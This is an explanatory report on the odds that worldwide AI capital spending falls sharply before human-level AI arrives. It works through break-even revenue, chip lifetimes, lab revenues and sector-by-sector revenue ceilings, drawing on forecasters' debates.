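# Will AI investment fall before human-level AI arrives? How to estimate the odds

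## What the question asks

Artificial intelligence (AI) companies now spend around a trillion dollars a year on chips, data centres and the power supplies for them. This is capital expenditure, which means spending on long-lived assets rather than on things like wages or electricity bills. Much of it comes from hyperscalers, the few very large companies that own worldwide cloud data centres, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Some comes from neoclouds, younger companies that rent out AI chips and usually buy them with borrowed money.

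All of them spend money before the revenue comes in. Some of their funders hope for human-level AI, meaning AI that can do virtually all cognitive work at least as well as skilled people, at no greater cost. A company that sold such a system could compete for much of the money now spent on salaries worldwide. Other funders would be satisfied with a series of good products. It's uncertain whether the spending will last until human-level AI arrives, and the narrow-payoff scenario is one way it could fall sooner.

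In that scenario, AI earns hundreds of billions of dollars a year from a limited range of jobs. Robots shift boxes in warehouses, cars drive themselves in dozens of cities, and software firms pay for tools that write most of their code. But AI still cannot do most of what an accountant or an office manager does in a week, and the AI companies have built for a much bigger market. When their funders stop believing that this market is close, spending on chips and data centres drops and stays down for years. Warehouses keep their robots and programmers keep their tools, so spending can fall without anyone concluding that AI was useless.

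### Where the idea comes from

AI forecasters and safety researchers mentioned the parts of this scenario separately, and mostly in passing, in conversations from 2019 to 2021. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Adam Gleave* (2019), Gleave, a doctoral student in AI safety at the University of California, Berkeley, listed reasons why artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly another name for human-level AI) might come soon. One was that rich companies had made it their mission, since OpenAI had just raised a billion dollars and DeepMind was spending heavily. But he said that could go away, adding, "if AI doesn't start making people money, I expect another AI winter." An AI winter is a period of years when funding for AI and interest in it collapse, as in the mid-1970s and the late 1980s.

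Gleave had in mind a winter in which AI fails to make money, whereas in the narrow-payoff scenario AI makes plenty and the funders leave anyway. Elsewhere in the interview he said that current techniques could probably yield useful applications, and he gave small variants of them only a 10–20% chance of leading to AGI. Together with his remark about a winter, these two remarks contain most of the scenario, but Gleave did not connect them.

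*Another AI Winter?*, a December 2019 post on the blog Bayesian Investor, came closer. It responded to the economist Robin Hanson, who had argued in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019) that the current AI boom looked much like earlier ones, that most of the value in tools lies in fairly specific tools, and that human-level AI was probably at least a century off. The blogger partly disagreed, and expected self-driving cars to bring sustained increases in AI-related revenue over the next decade. But that revenue, the blogger added, might not matter to the further development of AI, except by making investors modestly more confident. The narrow-payoff scenario depends on this weak link between revenue and further development, since it requires a product to succeed while the money for more advanced AI dries up.

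In September 2021 several forecasters debated what AI would do to the economy before it reached human level, and they often discussed simple robots. In Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, the safety researcher Paul Christiano expected robots to halve the human work in manufacturing, which would raise GDP very modestly, and to halve warehouse staff again. He also expected robot cars and trucks "driving everywhere". Eliezer Yudkowsky, another safety researcher, was less hopeful about such products and called a car that copes with 99% of road situations economically almost worthless. In *Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress*, Carl Shulman counted warehouses and driving among the businesses worth hundreds of billions of dollars that regulators would largely let AI enter.

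None of these forecasts involves the money running out. Christiano guessed that the whole effort to build transformative AI, including chip factories and data centres, would cost about $10 trillion. Shulman predicted that the use of AI chips would keep growing at enormous rates and that the buyers would profit. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky conceded that a forerunner of AGI might earn a lot from, say, superhuman translation, but only for the six months or so before AGI arrived and brought catastrophe.

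In a later session of the same debate, however, with Cotra and Yudkowsky, Christiano observed that no deep learning laboratory was close to paying for itself and that the hope of future wins was driving investment. Revenue and spending have both grown a great deal since then. As long as investors fund part of the spending in the hope of future wins, spending can fall if they lose that hope, even in a year when sales are good.

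### Four events that people confuse

Writers who expect trouble often speak of a bubble, as in the forum essay *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble popping*. A popped bubble can mean several things, with very different consequences for AI.

Share prices can fall even if AI investment doesn't. The price of a share depends on the growth that buyers expect, so it can fall while the company's sales are still rising, if they rise more slowly than expected. Shulman and Yudkowsky touched on this in 2021, when shares of the chip designer Nvidia had risen more than fiftyfold since 2014. Shulman noted that justifying the price would take "more crazy growth". A fall in share prices may make it harder for companies to fund data centres by selling shares, but construction can continue.

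Spending can also grow more slowly. If it rises by 75% one year and 10% the next, the second year still sets a record, but a supplier that planned for another 75% rise will be in trouble, and newspapers may well report a slump.

A fall in spending that lasts a few quarters is another separate case. Buyers may be waiting for a new generation of chips, or for a power company to connect a finished building. According to *Another AI Winter?*, a moderate bubble in Nvidia ended in 2018, and the company's revenue then declined slightly in both video gaming and data centres. The decline did not lead to an AI winter. The post found no explanation for why the two markets moved together.

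The event that matters for the narrow-payoff scenario is a fall in spending that lasts for years, which this report calls a pullback. A pullback occurs when yearly worldwide AI capital expenditure falls at least 30% from its peak and stays below the peak for at least two years. The 30% threshold excludes slower growth and small dips, and the two-year condition excludes pauses. Because the measure is worldwide, one company's retreat or a shift of building from one country to another counts only if the total falls.

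An invented example shows how much the answer depends on the question's wording. Suppose worldwide AI capital expenditure over eight years is 400, 700, 1,000, 1,100, 800, 680, 900 and 1,150 billion dollars. Spending peaks in year 4, falls to a low 38% below the peak in year 6, and passes the old peak in year 8.

| What the forecaster asks | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Does growth slow down? | Yes, in year 3 | Growth drops from 75% to 43% |
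| Does yearly spending fall? | Yes, in year 5 | 1,100 to 800 |
| Does it fall by 30% within a single year? | No | The steepest yearly fall is 27% |
| Is there a pullback? | Yes, in year 6 | 38% below the peak, and below it for three years |
| Does spending fall by half from the peak? | No | The low point is 62% of the peak |
| Does spending fall below its year 1 level? | No | The low point is 70% above year 1 |

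The definition measures a fall from the peak, so a pullback that begins after several more years of growth could still leave the world spending more on AI than it does now, as in the last row.

Yearly totals can also hide shorter falls. The 1,100 billion of year 4 might consist of quarters of 250, 300, 240 and 310 billion. Spending would then have fallen by a fifth between the second and third quarters, enough to alarm investors, even though the year's total was the highest so far.

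Dollars are only one possible measure. Chips deliver more computation per dollar over time, so the world's stock of computing power can keep growing through a year of lower spending. *Another AI Winter?* considered several other measures: publicity aimed at laymen, venture capital, attendance at AI conferences, and the computing power that researchers use. Its author thought computing power was much more important than the rest. For AI as a whole over the next five years or so, the paper gave a 10% chance of a clear decline, a 40% chance of clearly no decline, and a 50% chance of an ambiguous answer, with the measures disagreeing.

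Readers of the post ran into the same problem when they discussed DeepMind. Hanson had suggested that forecasters predict whether the company's staff would shrink by 20% in a year. One commenter thought that cuts among the people who built applications would reveal little. Another replied that a retreat from applications into research is exactly what an AI winter looks like. Forecasting capital expenditure leaves less room for such disputes, but it ignores much of what people mean by a winter.

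### Narrow systems and narrow payoffs

A narrow application is a product that earns money from a bounded set of tasks, whether or not the model behind it is general. The term "narrow AI", by contrast, usually describes the system itself. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human players of the board game Go, was a narrow system because it could do nothing else. A modern language model is general enough to draft a contract, explain a blood test and write a program, but if nearly all its revenue comes from programmers, its payoff is narrow.

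Narrow systems can also have a payoff as broad as the economy. In the interview with AI Impacts, Gleave raised the possibility that people might one day have so many narrow systems that together they could do basically everything. Whether current AI is general therefore tells us little about the scenario. Where the revenue comes from is better evidence. If a few uses, such as coding and customer service, bring in most of it, and sales elsewhere stay small year after year, the payoff is narrow.

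A business can be sound and growing without giving anyone a reason to build another giant data centre, and physical products are the clearest cases. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a writer on robotics describes Starship's delivery robots, wheeled boxes that bring people lunch, driving along the pavement at four miles an hour. The robots seemed to work well when the writer first saw them, and six years later the company was far bigger. The writer still uses them as an example of how things in the physical world take longer than people expect.

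An AI's intellectual achievements are also a poor guide to how much its makers will earn. In the 2021 debate with colleagues, Christiano gave a one in three chance that AI would prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, before the world economy was growing at a sustained 7% a year. He added that it was not at all clear to him where formal mathematics ranks among the useful things AI could do.

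### The possible outcomes

The table shows how three things could combine over a fixed period, such as the next ten years: whether a pullback happens, whether human-level AI comes before it, and whether narrow applications earn large revenue. "Large" means hundreds of billions of dollars a year when spending peaks, since a downturn could itself shrink the revenue. The bold cell is the narrow-payoff scenario.

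| | Narrow revenue large | Narrow revenue small |
|---|---|---|
| Pullback before human-level AI | **Narrow-payoff scenario: useful products, but too little revenue to sustain the spending** | The products disappoint and the money leaves, as in Gleave's AI winter |
| Human-level AI first, pullback afterwards | Products help to fund the work to the end; builders then cut back, perhaps because they have overbuilt | Hope pays for the work to the end; builders then cut back |
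| Human-level AI, no pullback | Products help to fund the work, and spending holds up afterwards | Hope pays for the work, and spending holds up afterwards |
| No pullback and no human-level AI | A large, lasting industry that sells useful tools | Funders keep paying for years with little to show for it |

Forecasts often combine the two cells in the top row. Someone who puts the chance of a pullback before human-level AI at 30% is giving the narrow-payoff scenario at most 30%, because that figure also covers cases where the products sell badly. In the narrow-payoff scenario, human-level AI could still arrive some years after the pullback, on a smaller budget or in a second boom.

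The period needs an end date, or the question becomes too easy. If Hanson was right that human-level AI is a century or more away, a pullback before then is close to certain, because few industries go a hundred years without a deep slump in investment. An investor or a government would learn almost nothing from that about the next five years. The definition of human-level AI matters for the same reason. Hanson pointed out to AI Impacts that survey respondents thought most people losing their jobs was about twice as far away as computers being able to do nearly everything. Defining human-level AI by job losses therefore leaves far more time for a pullback to come first than defining it by ability.

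## How much revenue the spending needs

In the narrow-payoff scenario, AI earns a lot of money but not enough to break even. Break-even revenue is the yearly revenue that covers an investment's running costs, its depreciation and the return its funders require. It depends mainly on how much companies spend and how long their purchases last, and published estimates disagree about both.

### What companies are spending in 2026

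The firmest figures are the spending forecasts that companies give investors each quarter. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, added up the October forecasts of four American companies and got $720–740 billion for 2026. Amazon expects to spend about $220 billion, Google $195–205 billion, Microsoft $170 billion and Meta $135–145 billion. Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, gives the same figures for Amazon and Microsoft. In the third quarter, the four spent over $210 billion, 84% more than a year earlier.

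The research firm TrendForce, whose figures appear in Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*, adds Oracle and the Chinese companies ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu to those four. *Peak Growth in AI Capex May Be Behind Us*, from the investment firm Apollo, gives a consensus forecast for hyperscalers but doesn't name them. According to EconoTimes' *Big Tech Earnings Put AI Returns in Focus Ahead of Fed Decision* (2026), the hyperscaler estimate from the financial data company FactSet includes customer prepayments and finance leases, which are long rentals that accountants treat much like purchases.

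Spending estimates also differ in what they cover. IDC's *AI Infrastructure Spending Holds Near $90 Billion in Q1 2026* (2026) covers only servers and storage for AI, not the buildings that house them. Dell'Oro Group's *Global Data Center Capex Projection Passes $1 Trillion* covers data centres of every kind, including equipment for ordinary computing. Dell'Oro's later forecast, *AI buildout maintains momentum as datacentre capex to surpass $3tn by 2030*, includes customers ranging from neoclouds to telecoms operators. JPMorgan's estimate, reported in Gulf Times' *Shifting AI market narrative amid dizzying capex projections* (2026), covers AI worldwide.

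| Estimate | Total for 2026 | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| IDC | $497 billion | AI servers and storage worldwide |
| Fitzgerald | $720–740 billion | All capital expenditure by four US companies |
| FactSet, in EconoTimes | about $800 billion | Hyperscalers, with finance leases and customer prepayments |
| JPMorgan, in Gulf Times | $900 billion | AI worldwide |
| TrendForce, in Telecompaper | $957 billion | All capital expenditure by nine cloud companies |
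| Apollo | about $1 trillion | Hyperscalers, without names |
| Dell’Oro Group | over $1 trillion | Data centres worldwide, for AI or not |

Only JPMorgan's figure is meant to measure worldwide AI capital expenditure and nothing else. Company totals include spending on other things. Amazon, for example, spent about $79 billion in the third quarter, of which $51 billion went to its cloud division. The totals also miss some AI spending. Meta owns a fifth of two data centre projects in Louisiana and Texas, expected to cost $41 billion, and will rent the buildings once they open. Fitzgerald doesn't know whether even Meta's own fifth will appear in its reported capital expenditure. Adding the neoclouds' spending to the hyperscalers' would capture some of the missing spending, but it could count the same chips twice, once when a neocloud buys them and again when a hyperscaler records a finance lease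 on them.

About $1 trillion is a reasonable estimate of worldwide spending, though perhaps a tenth too high if JPMorgan is right. Some of that reflects higher prices rather than more computing, since Dell'Oro Group found that more expensive memory and storage had raised the cost of servers. The funders need the same return on the part due to higher prices as on the rest.

### From spending to break-even revenue

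Suppose companies spend $1 trillion in one year, with $600 billion going to chips that last five years and $400 billion to buildings and power supplies that last twenty.

The first cost is depreciation. Accountants spread the price of an asset over the years in which it is useful. Spreading $600 billion of chips over 5 years gives $120 billion a year, and spreading $400 billion of buildings and power supplies over 20 years gives $20 billion, for a total of $140 billion a year.

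The funders also want a return, because they could have invested elsewhere. If they require 10% a year, that comes to $100 billion in the first year. The amount falls later, because the revenue that covers depreciation gradually repays the funders, and they need a return only on the money not yet repaid.

Finally, somebody has to pay for electricity, repairs and staff. The example allows $60 billion a year for these running costs. Altogether:

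break-even revenue = depreciation + (required return × capital not yet recovered) + running costs

= 140 + (10% × 1,000) + 60 = $300 billion a year

Each dollar of spending thus requires about thirty cents of revenue a year at first. The split between chips and buildings makes only a modest difference. Alphabet, Google's parent company, said that about 65% of its third-quarter spending on technical infrastructure went on servers and networking equipment (Fitzgerald). *Bubble or Boom* (Sterling, 2026) reports that about three quarters of Microsoft's quarterly spending went on short-lived assets. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) puts chips and other gear at around 80% of a data centre's cost. At 80%, break-even revenue in the example rises from $300 billion to $330 billion. The required return matters more, as raising it from 10% to 15% would add $50 billion.

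The $300 billion is the revenue that data centre owners need. Customers would have to spend more than that, because they usually buy AI from a company that rents the computing and has other costs of its own. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, rents most of its computing. In the second quarter of 2026 it had revenue of $11.6 billion and computing costs of $5.6 billion, according to Tully, so it sold about two dollars' worth of AI for each dollar of computing. The difference has to cover staff and research before there is any profit. If every AI company had the same ratio, customers would pay about $620 billion for AI that used $300 billion of computing.

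Break-even revenue matters most before a company buys chips. Once it owns them, it will keep them running as long as they bring in more than the $60 billion of running costs, because switching them off wouldn't recover the purchase price. If revenue falls short of break-even, the company will probably cut its next order and leave its existing data centres on. AI use could therefore keep growing while investment falls.

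### Five years of spending

Revenue must still cover one year's purchases after the next year's are made. The table repeats the example for five years, with $1 trillion of new spending each year. Amounts are in billions of dollars.

| Year | Depreciation | Return on capital | Running costs | Break-even revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 140 | 100 | 60 | 300 |
| 2 | 280 | 186 | 120 | 586 |
| 3 | 420 | 258 | 180 | 858 |
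| 4 | 560 | 316 | 240 | 1,116 |
| 5 | 700 | 360 | 300 | 1,360 |

In year 2 the funders need a return of $100 billion on the new trillion but only $86 billion on the first, because they have already recovered $140 billion of it. By year 5 the industry needs almost $1.4 trillion a year in revenue, even though its yearly spending hasn't grown. In year 6 the revenue needed rises much more slowly, reaching about $1.41 trillion, because the first chips wear out and drop out of the calculation.

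The table also shows why a company can look healthy early in a boom. Alphabet bought $51.4 billion of property and equipment in the third quarter but recorded only $8.4 billion of depreciation (Rijo, 2026, *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*). Its profit was large even though its operations brought in less cash than it spent on property and equipment. If 65% of those purchases last six years and the rest last twenty, they will add about $6.5 billion a year to its costs, and the next quarter's purchases will add more.

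### How long chips last

The example was based on chips lasting five years. Nobody knows whether that is right, partly because most AI hardware is less than three years old. IDC puts spending on AI servers and storage at $153 billion in 2024, $318 billion in 2025 and $497 billion in 2026. Alphabet depreciates its servers and networking equipment over six years.

In November 2025 the investor Michael Burry, known for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 crisis, accused the hyperscalers of inflating their profits by assuming too long a useful life for their equipment. The worry is that newer chips do the same work for less, so customers won't pay much for old ones, even though a three-year-old chip usually still works. Construction delays make this worse, because chips in storage age without bringing in revenue. Sterling describes internal emails from August in which Amazon expected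 to receive about $5 billion of Nvidia racks before it could deploy them, and about $3 billion more each month. Amazon said that keeping hardware near its sites like this was routine.

The case for longer chip lifetimes is that customers will rent even old chips when computing is scarce. Chittum reports that Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, told analysts in October that demand still exceeded supply. But that evidence comes from a boom, and a chip's lifetime matters most to its owner in a slump. If spending on AI falls, customers will have more chips to choose from, and the oldest may be the first to lose their renters. A chip's lifetime therefore depends partly on whether AI spending falls, which is what the forecaster is trying to predict.

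With three-year chips, the first trillion dollars of spending needs $380 billion a year in revenue instead of $300 billion, and with seven-year chips it needs about $266 billion. The effect is less simple over five years of spending, as shown below in billions of dollars.

| Chip life | Needed in year 1 | Needed in year 3 | Needed in year 5 | Year 5, for each year's purchase of chips still in use |
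|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 380 | 1,074 | 1,180 | 393 |
| 5 years | 300 | 858 | 1,360 | 272 |
| 7 years | 266 | 765 | 1,223 | 245 |

The revenue the industry needs in year 5 is lowest if chips last only three years, because the chips from years 1 and 2 are gone by then, along with their running costs. But fewer chips remain, so each has to bring in about 45% more than if chips lasted five years. Companies that wanted to replace the lost computing power would have to spend more than $1 trillion a year.

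Changing the chips' assumed lifetime in the accounts moves their cost from one year to another without changing how much they earn. A company that spreads the cost of $600 billion of chips evenly over six years records $100 billion a year. If the chips turn out to be worthless after three years, it has recorded half their cost and must write off the other $300 billion at once. Investors might then learn in a single quarter that several years of reported profits were too high.

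### What AI earns now

Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, put the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion by July 2026. Annualized revenue, or run rate, is what a company would earn in a year if it kept up its recent pace. It has no standard definition. A company may extrapolate from a quarter, a month or even one day, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut*. OpenAI declined to tell Forlini how it calculates its figure. According to Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, OpenAI combines income from active subscriptions with a projection of how much customers will use its products over a year.

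A fast-growing company's run rate is far above its revenue over the past year. Anthropic's second-quarter revenue, multiplied by four, gives $46 billion a year, but its revenue over the twelve months to June was only about $20 billion. That total includes $16.3 billion from the first half of 2026. The rest is inferred from its 2025 revenue of nearly $4.6 billion, which Dina (2026) reports in *'We must pay Google the difference'*.

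Todd's total for July may have been too high. In October, AI shares fell on a report that OpenAI's annualized revenue was much lower than people had believed (Wheatley 2026, *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower*). Forlini, citing the Wall Street Journal's anonymous sources, reports that OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months before and about 20% below the company's target. Revenue had grown by 50% between the second and third quarters. The sources partly blamed the poor reception of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 model, while OpenAI pointed out that its annualized revenue from businesses had doubled in the third quarter.

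If Anthropic's revenue had stayed at its second-quarter level, the two companies' combined revenue would now be about $96 billion a year. Anthropic probably did better than that, since its revenue rose from $4.7 billion in the first quarter to $11.6 billion in the second. So $100 billion is a cautious estimate of their combined annual revenue, even after OpenAI's bad autumn.

Cloud companies report higher revenue. Google Cloud took in $30.7 billion in the third quarter, more than double the year before, and kept 36% of it as operating profit, according to the Japanese investment blog Lounge Toritaro's *Alphabet（GOOGL）2026年Q3決算* (2026). Microsoft's cloud business, Azure, grew by 48% to $33.2 billion, as the Ukrainian news site InternetUA reports in *Техногіганти витратять $750 млрд на штучний інтелект* (2026). Adding these sums to the revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic would count much of the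 money twice. If a customer pays Anthropic $100, and Anthropic pays a cloud company $48 of that for computing, as its second-quarter figures suggest, the two companies together report $148 of revenue, although the customer paid only $100. Dina lists Anthropic's commitments of $111.1 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $31.4 billion to Microsoft, over seven to ten years.

OpenAI's payments to cloud companies raise a further problem, because OpenAI spends much more than it earns. It had an operating loss of $13.5 billion last quarter, according to Landymore, and expects to use up $45 billion of cash this year. Some of what it pays for computing therefore comes from its investors. The cloud companies record this money as revenue, but it would stop if investors stopped funding OpenAI. Cloud revenue could then fall even if OpenAI's own customers kept paying as much as before.

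A sounder method is to count only what final customers pay. This includes what they pay the AI labs, what other businesses pay cloud providers for AI computing, and sales of AI products such as Microsoft's Copilot assistant. The total is hard to find because the revenue figures for Google Cloud and Azure mix AI with ordinary storage and computing. Rijo notes that Google Cloud also sells complete systems built on Google's own AI chips. Such a sale is revenue for Google but may be capital expenditure for the buyer.

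AI can also earn money that isn't counted as AI revenue, for instance by helping a company choose which advertisement to show. But it can reduce a company's other revenue too. Growth in Google's search revenue slowed to 12% in the third quarter, and Chittum reports that investors fear AI is taking business from search. Revenue that a company merely moves from search to a chatbot doesn't help pay for the chips.

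TrendForce's figures imply that its nine companies spent about $465 billion in 2025, on top of the $957 billion for 2026. Under the worked example's assumptions, those two years of purchases need about $420 billion of revenue a year, and OpenAI and Anthropic together bring in about a quarter of that. This rough comparison overstates the gap, because much of the equipment does ordinary computing, some of it isn't running yet, and many other companies sell AI. But unless those companies' AI sales are several times larger than the two labs', the spending still depends on future revenue growth.

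### David Cahn's argument

David Cahn, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, concluded in 2025 that only AGI could provide that growth and justify the investments companies were proposing for the coming decade. His essay *AI CapEx Now Hinges on Deus ex machina* considers proposals for data centres that would draw 100 or even 250 gigawatts. A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. At the time, ChatGPT was earning about $12 billion a year and Anthropic about $5 billion.

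The argument didn't apply equally to every company. To Cahn, Microsoft and Amazon seemed to be concentrating on getting customers to use existing models. Oracle, Meta and the neocloud CoreWeave were "going all in", and Cahn could explain the scale of their building only by the hope of AGI. The spending implied a rising chance of AGI, yet several leading researchers were pushing back their forecasts of when it would come. Cahn suggested that the boom might delay AGI, because the labs were luring students out of PhD programmes and rewarding work that produces results within three years.

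Cahn is an investor at Sequoia, which backs AI start-ups, so he sees the industry's finances up close. He isn't a neutral observer, though, because start-ups that rent computing would benefit if others built too much of it and prices fell. His account of the science also dates from 2025, but the financial half of his argument doesn't depend on that account, because it concerns how much revenue the spending needs.

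But the two labs' revenue has grown about sixfold since Cahn wrote, from about $17 billion a year. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was fourteen times that of a year earlier. According to Fitzgerald, Amazon told investors in October that its cloud division could grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028, and reach a trillion dollars of yearly revenue within five to ten years. Amazon has an incentive to sound optimistic in public, though, and much of its cloud revenue has nothing to do with AI.

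If 2026 is year 1 of the worked example, AI revenue would have to reach $1.36 trillion by 2030. That requires growth of about 92% a year from $100 billion, or 61% a year if other companies' AI sales bring today's total to $200 billion. The two labs' revenue has grown much faster than either rate over the past year, but OpenAI's has hardly grown since September. Two months are too few to establish a trend, particularly when one disappointing model may explain the slowdown. But many such pauses would make it hard for a company to double its sales every year.

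Cahn's claim is also much stronger for some building plans than others. If a gigawatt of data centres costs $50 billion, 100 gigawatts cost $5 trillion, the same as five years of spending in the example. Building 250 gigawatts over the same five years would require about $3.4 trillion of yearly revenue by the end, or around 3% of world GDP.

One of Cahn's readers replied that AI agents could justify the spending without being AGI. The reader put world output at $110 trillion a year and wages at $55 trillion, and assumed that AI would raise output by 3% and cut wage costs by 1%. On those figures, which the reader admitted were rather arbitrary, businesses would gain almost $3.9 trillion a year.

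However, the companies that sell AI would receive only part of that gain. They would need to collect about 35% of it to earn $1.36 trillion, and competition makes this harder because customers can switch to a cheaper supplier. OpenAI already faces strong competition from Anthropic and a popular new model from Google, and in early December Amazon released its first open model, according to Forlini. If rivals keep prices down, AI could be worth trillions of dollars to the businesses that use it without earning its sellers enough to pay for the data centres.

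## What narrow applications could earn

Narrow applications can support the spending only if enough of their value reaches the companies that sell AI. A forecaster can estimate this amount one industry at a time, starting with the work the industry pays people to do and narrowing it to the part an AI company could charge for. In the long run, revenue from AI can't exceed what customers gain from it, because they won't pay more than that.

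### The ceiling formula

The estimate multiplies four numbers:

AI revenue = sector size × share of tasks × saving × seller's part

Sector size is what the industry spends each year on the work in question, mostly wages. The share of tasks is the fraction of that spending that goes on tasks AI could take over. The saving is the fraction of those wages left after the customer pays for robots, repairs, electricity, the people who still have to help, and anything else the new system needs except the AI. The seller's part is the fraction of the saving that the AI company charges. At 100%, the formula gives the most the AI company could earn, because the customer would gain nothing by buying. Competition makes a lower figure more realistic.

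American warehouse work is one example. *Amazon raises minimum starting pay for full-time core operations employees to $20/hour* (Madan, 2026) reports that Amazon's core operations staff in the United States earn nearly $24 an hour on average. That is about $48,000 for 2,000 hours a year, or $60,000 with a quarter added for benefits and payroll taxes. *亚马逊“机器人员工”数量突破100万台，人类员工数量超150万人* (IT之家, 2026) puts Amazon's whole workforce at over 1.5 million worldwide. If five million Americans do this kind of work for all employers together, the sector spends $300 billion a year on it.

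Amazon has more than a million robots, but most of them only move things around, and only a few thousand are arms that can pick up a product or a parcel. The Chinese article *百万台机器人之后，亚马逊还在解决取货难题* (虎嗅网, 2026) gives results for Vulcan, an arm that reaches into crowded shelf compartments. In early 2025, about 19% of requests went to a human worker because the software couldn't plan a way to get the item out. When the arm tried, it succeeded 4,690 times out of 5,157, or 91%. If both figures describe the same set of requests, Vulcan completed about 73% of them. Each failure sends the shelf on an extra trip to a human worker. Picking is also only one of the jobs in a warehouse, so the example assumes that robots could do half of all the paid work, worth $150 billion.

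Suppose the robots and everything that goes with them cost half as much as the workers did, saving $75 billion a year. If the AI company can charge 40% of that saving, its revenue is $30 billion, and the warehouse owners keep the other $45 billion.

The percentages are assumptions, and the table shows what happens when they change.

| | Pessimistic | Middle | Optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sector size | $300 billion | $300 billion | $300 billion |
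| Share of tasks | 25% | 50% | 80% |
| Saving | 30% | 50% | 70% |
| Seller's part | 20% | 40% | 50% |
| AI revenue | $4.5 billion | $30 billion | $84 billion |

Each percentage differs by at most about a factor of three between the outer columns, but the results differ by a factor of almost nineteen because the errors multiply. Forecasters using this method should therefore report a wide range.

Some of the money will also never appear as AI revenue. Amazon develops its own robots, so its savings show up as lower costs, and no outside AI company gets paid. Those savings can still help pay for data centres because Amazon builds so many of them, but a supermarket chain that developed its own robots would have no such use for the money.

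### Shulman's survey of the economy

In Shulman and Yudkowsky's 2021 debate, Shulman went through the official breakdown of US GDP by industry to rebut the claim that regulation would block any large economic gain from AI. He found room for AI in one industry after another.

Manufacturing was worth trillions. The law already allowed robotic factories, and manufacturers could put new factories wherever the rules were friendliest. But robots could do too few tasks cheaply enough, which had stopped Tesla's plans for a more fully robotic factory. Warehouses had little regulation, and Shulman thought robot software was limiting Amazon's warehouses. Regulators had been keen to permit self-driving cars once they had accidents no more often than human drivers, a standard he thought Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, had not yet reached.

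Restaurants, grocery shops and hotels came to around a trillion dollars. Shulman thought AI that took orders and tracked stock would be worth hundreds of billions there, even without robots. Software came to close to half a trillion, and almost nobody regulates how programmers write it. Translation came to tens of billions. Only licensed people may practise medicine and law, but they could pass on the machine's advice and serve many more clients.

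Shulman described the size of markets and the value AI might create in them, but he didn't estimate what AI companies would be paid. The next table estimates this by applying the formula to five of his sectors. It uses $300 billion where he said "hundreds of billions" and $50 billion for translation. The percentages are again assumptions, and the assumed saving is larger where the customer doesn't have to buy machines.

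| US sector | Size, in billions | Share of tasks | Saving | Seller's part | AI revenue, in billions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouses and logistics | $300 | 50% | 50% | 40% | $30 |
| Driving | $300 | 50% | 50% | 40% | $30 |
| Restaurants, groceries and hotels | $1,000 | 20% | 50% | 40% | $40 |
| Software | $500 | 50% | 80% | 50% | $100 |
| Translation | $50 | 60% | 80% | 25% | $6 |
| Total | $2,150 | | | | $206 |

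The total is about a tenth of the sectors' size, and almost half of it comes from software. Using industry output inflates the total, because output includes rent and profit as well as wages, and AI can't replace rent. But the total also leaves out finance, manufacturing and medicine, which makes it too low, and it covers only the United States. If the rest of the world paid twice as much as America, the worldwide total would be about $620 billion.

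Shulman went further. He thought that large numbers of extremely charismatic chatbots, working as salespeople and coaching manual workers, could more than double GDP. But AI that could do that would be close to human-level AI, so its revenue would be little evidence of what narrow applications could earn.

### Yudkowsky's objections

Yudkowsky doubted that people would use the technology as sensibly as Shulman's list implied. He objected that the list included many hopeful possibilities without saying how much to allow for things going wrong. The same reasoning at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, he said, would have predicted that some country would let factories make mRNA vaccines well before the American drug regulator approved them, and that countries such as Israel would buy them early and prove that they worked. That didn't happen. Nor had anyone introduced 99% reliable robot cars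 to new cities, with fences and electronic gates to keep them out of trouble.

Shulman answered that start-ups were free to design drugs with AI, even though the pharmaceutical industry was in the most heavily regulated tenth of the economy. He added that past growth figures already reflect a normal rate of folly, so forecasts based on them allow for it, and that AI would still have a very large effect after this adjustment.

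That is a good defence of a forecast based on how earlier technologies affected growth. It works less well for a sum over sectors, because the size of the warehouse industry doesn't account for warehouses that never buy robots, so the forecaster has to adjust for them. If robots could do half the work but owners have converted only a fifth of their warehouses by 2030, AI revenue from warehouses that year is $6 billion instead of $30 billion.

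Yudkowsky also pointed out that Amazon can't ship ten times as much just because its warehouse costs fall to a tenth. The formula already reflects this limit, since it keeps the sector at its present size. Suppose warehouse labour makes up 5% of the price of a delivered kettle. Eliminating it would make the kettle 5% cheaper, and people would buy only slightly more kettles.

Shulman replied that Amazon's sales had grown faster than its logistics costs had fallen, and that it still had plenty of market share to win. But sales that Amazon takes from other shops don't enlarge the industry, and those shops then need fewer robots. Yudkowsky therefore has the better argument about the industry as a whole.

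Shulman expected good automatic translation, by contrast, to create hundreds of billions of dollars of value a year, many times what translators earn, because companies could outsource work to people who speak other languages. Yudkowsky found this kind of gain more plausible, but said he had expected working universal translators ever since GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, and they hadn't come. General chatbots now translate routinely, but most of the value goes to the company that hires abroad, which may get the translation through a subscription it already pays for.

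### Robots in factories and warehouses

Factories worldwide had a record 5 million industrial robots in 2025 and installed more than 600,000 new ones that year, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. The federation expects installations to grow about 7% a year from 2026, reaching 806,000 in 2029. That growth is healthy for a machinery business but far below what AI companies need.

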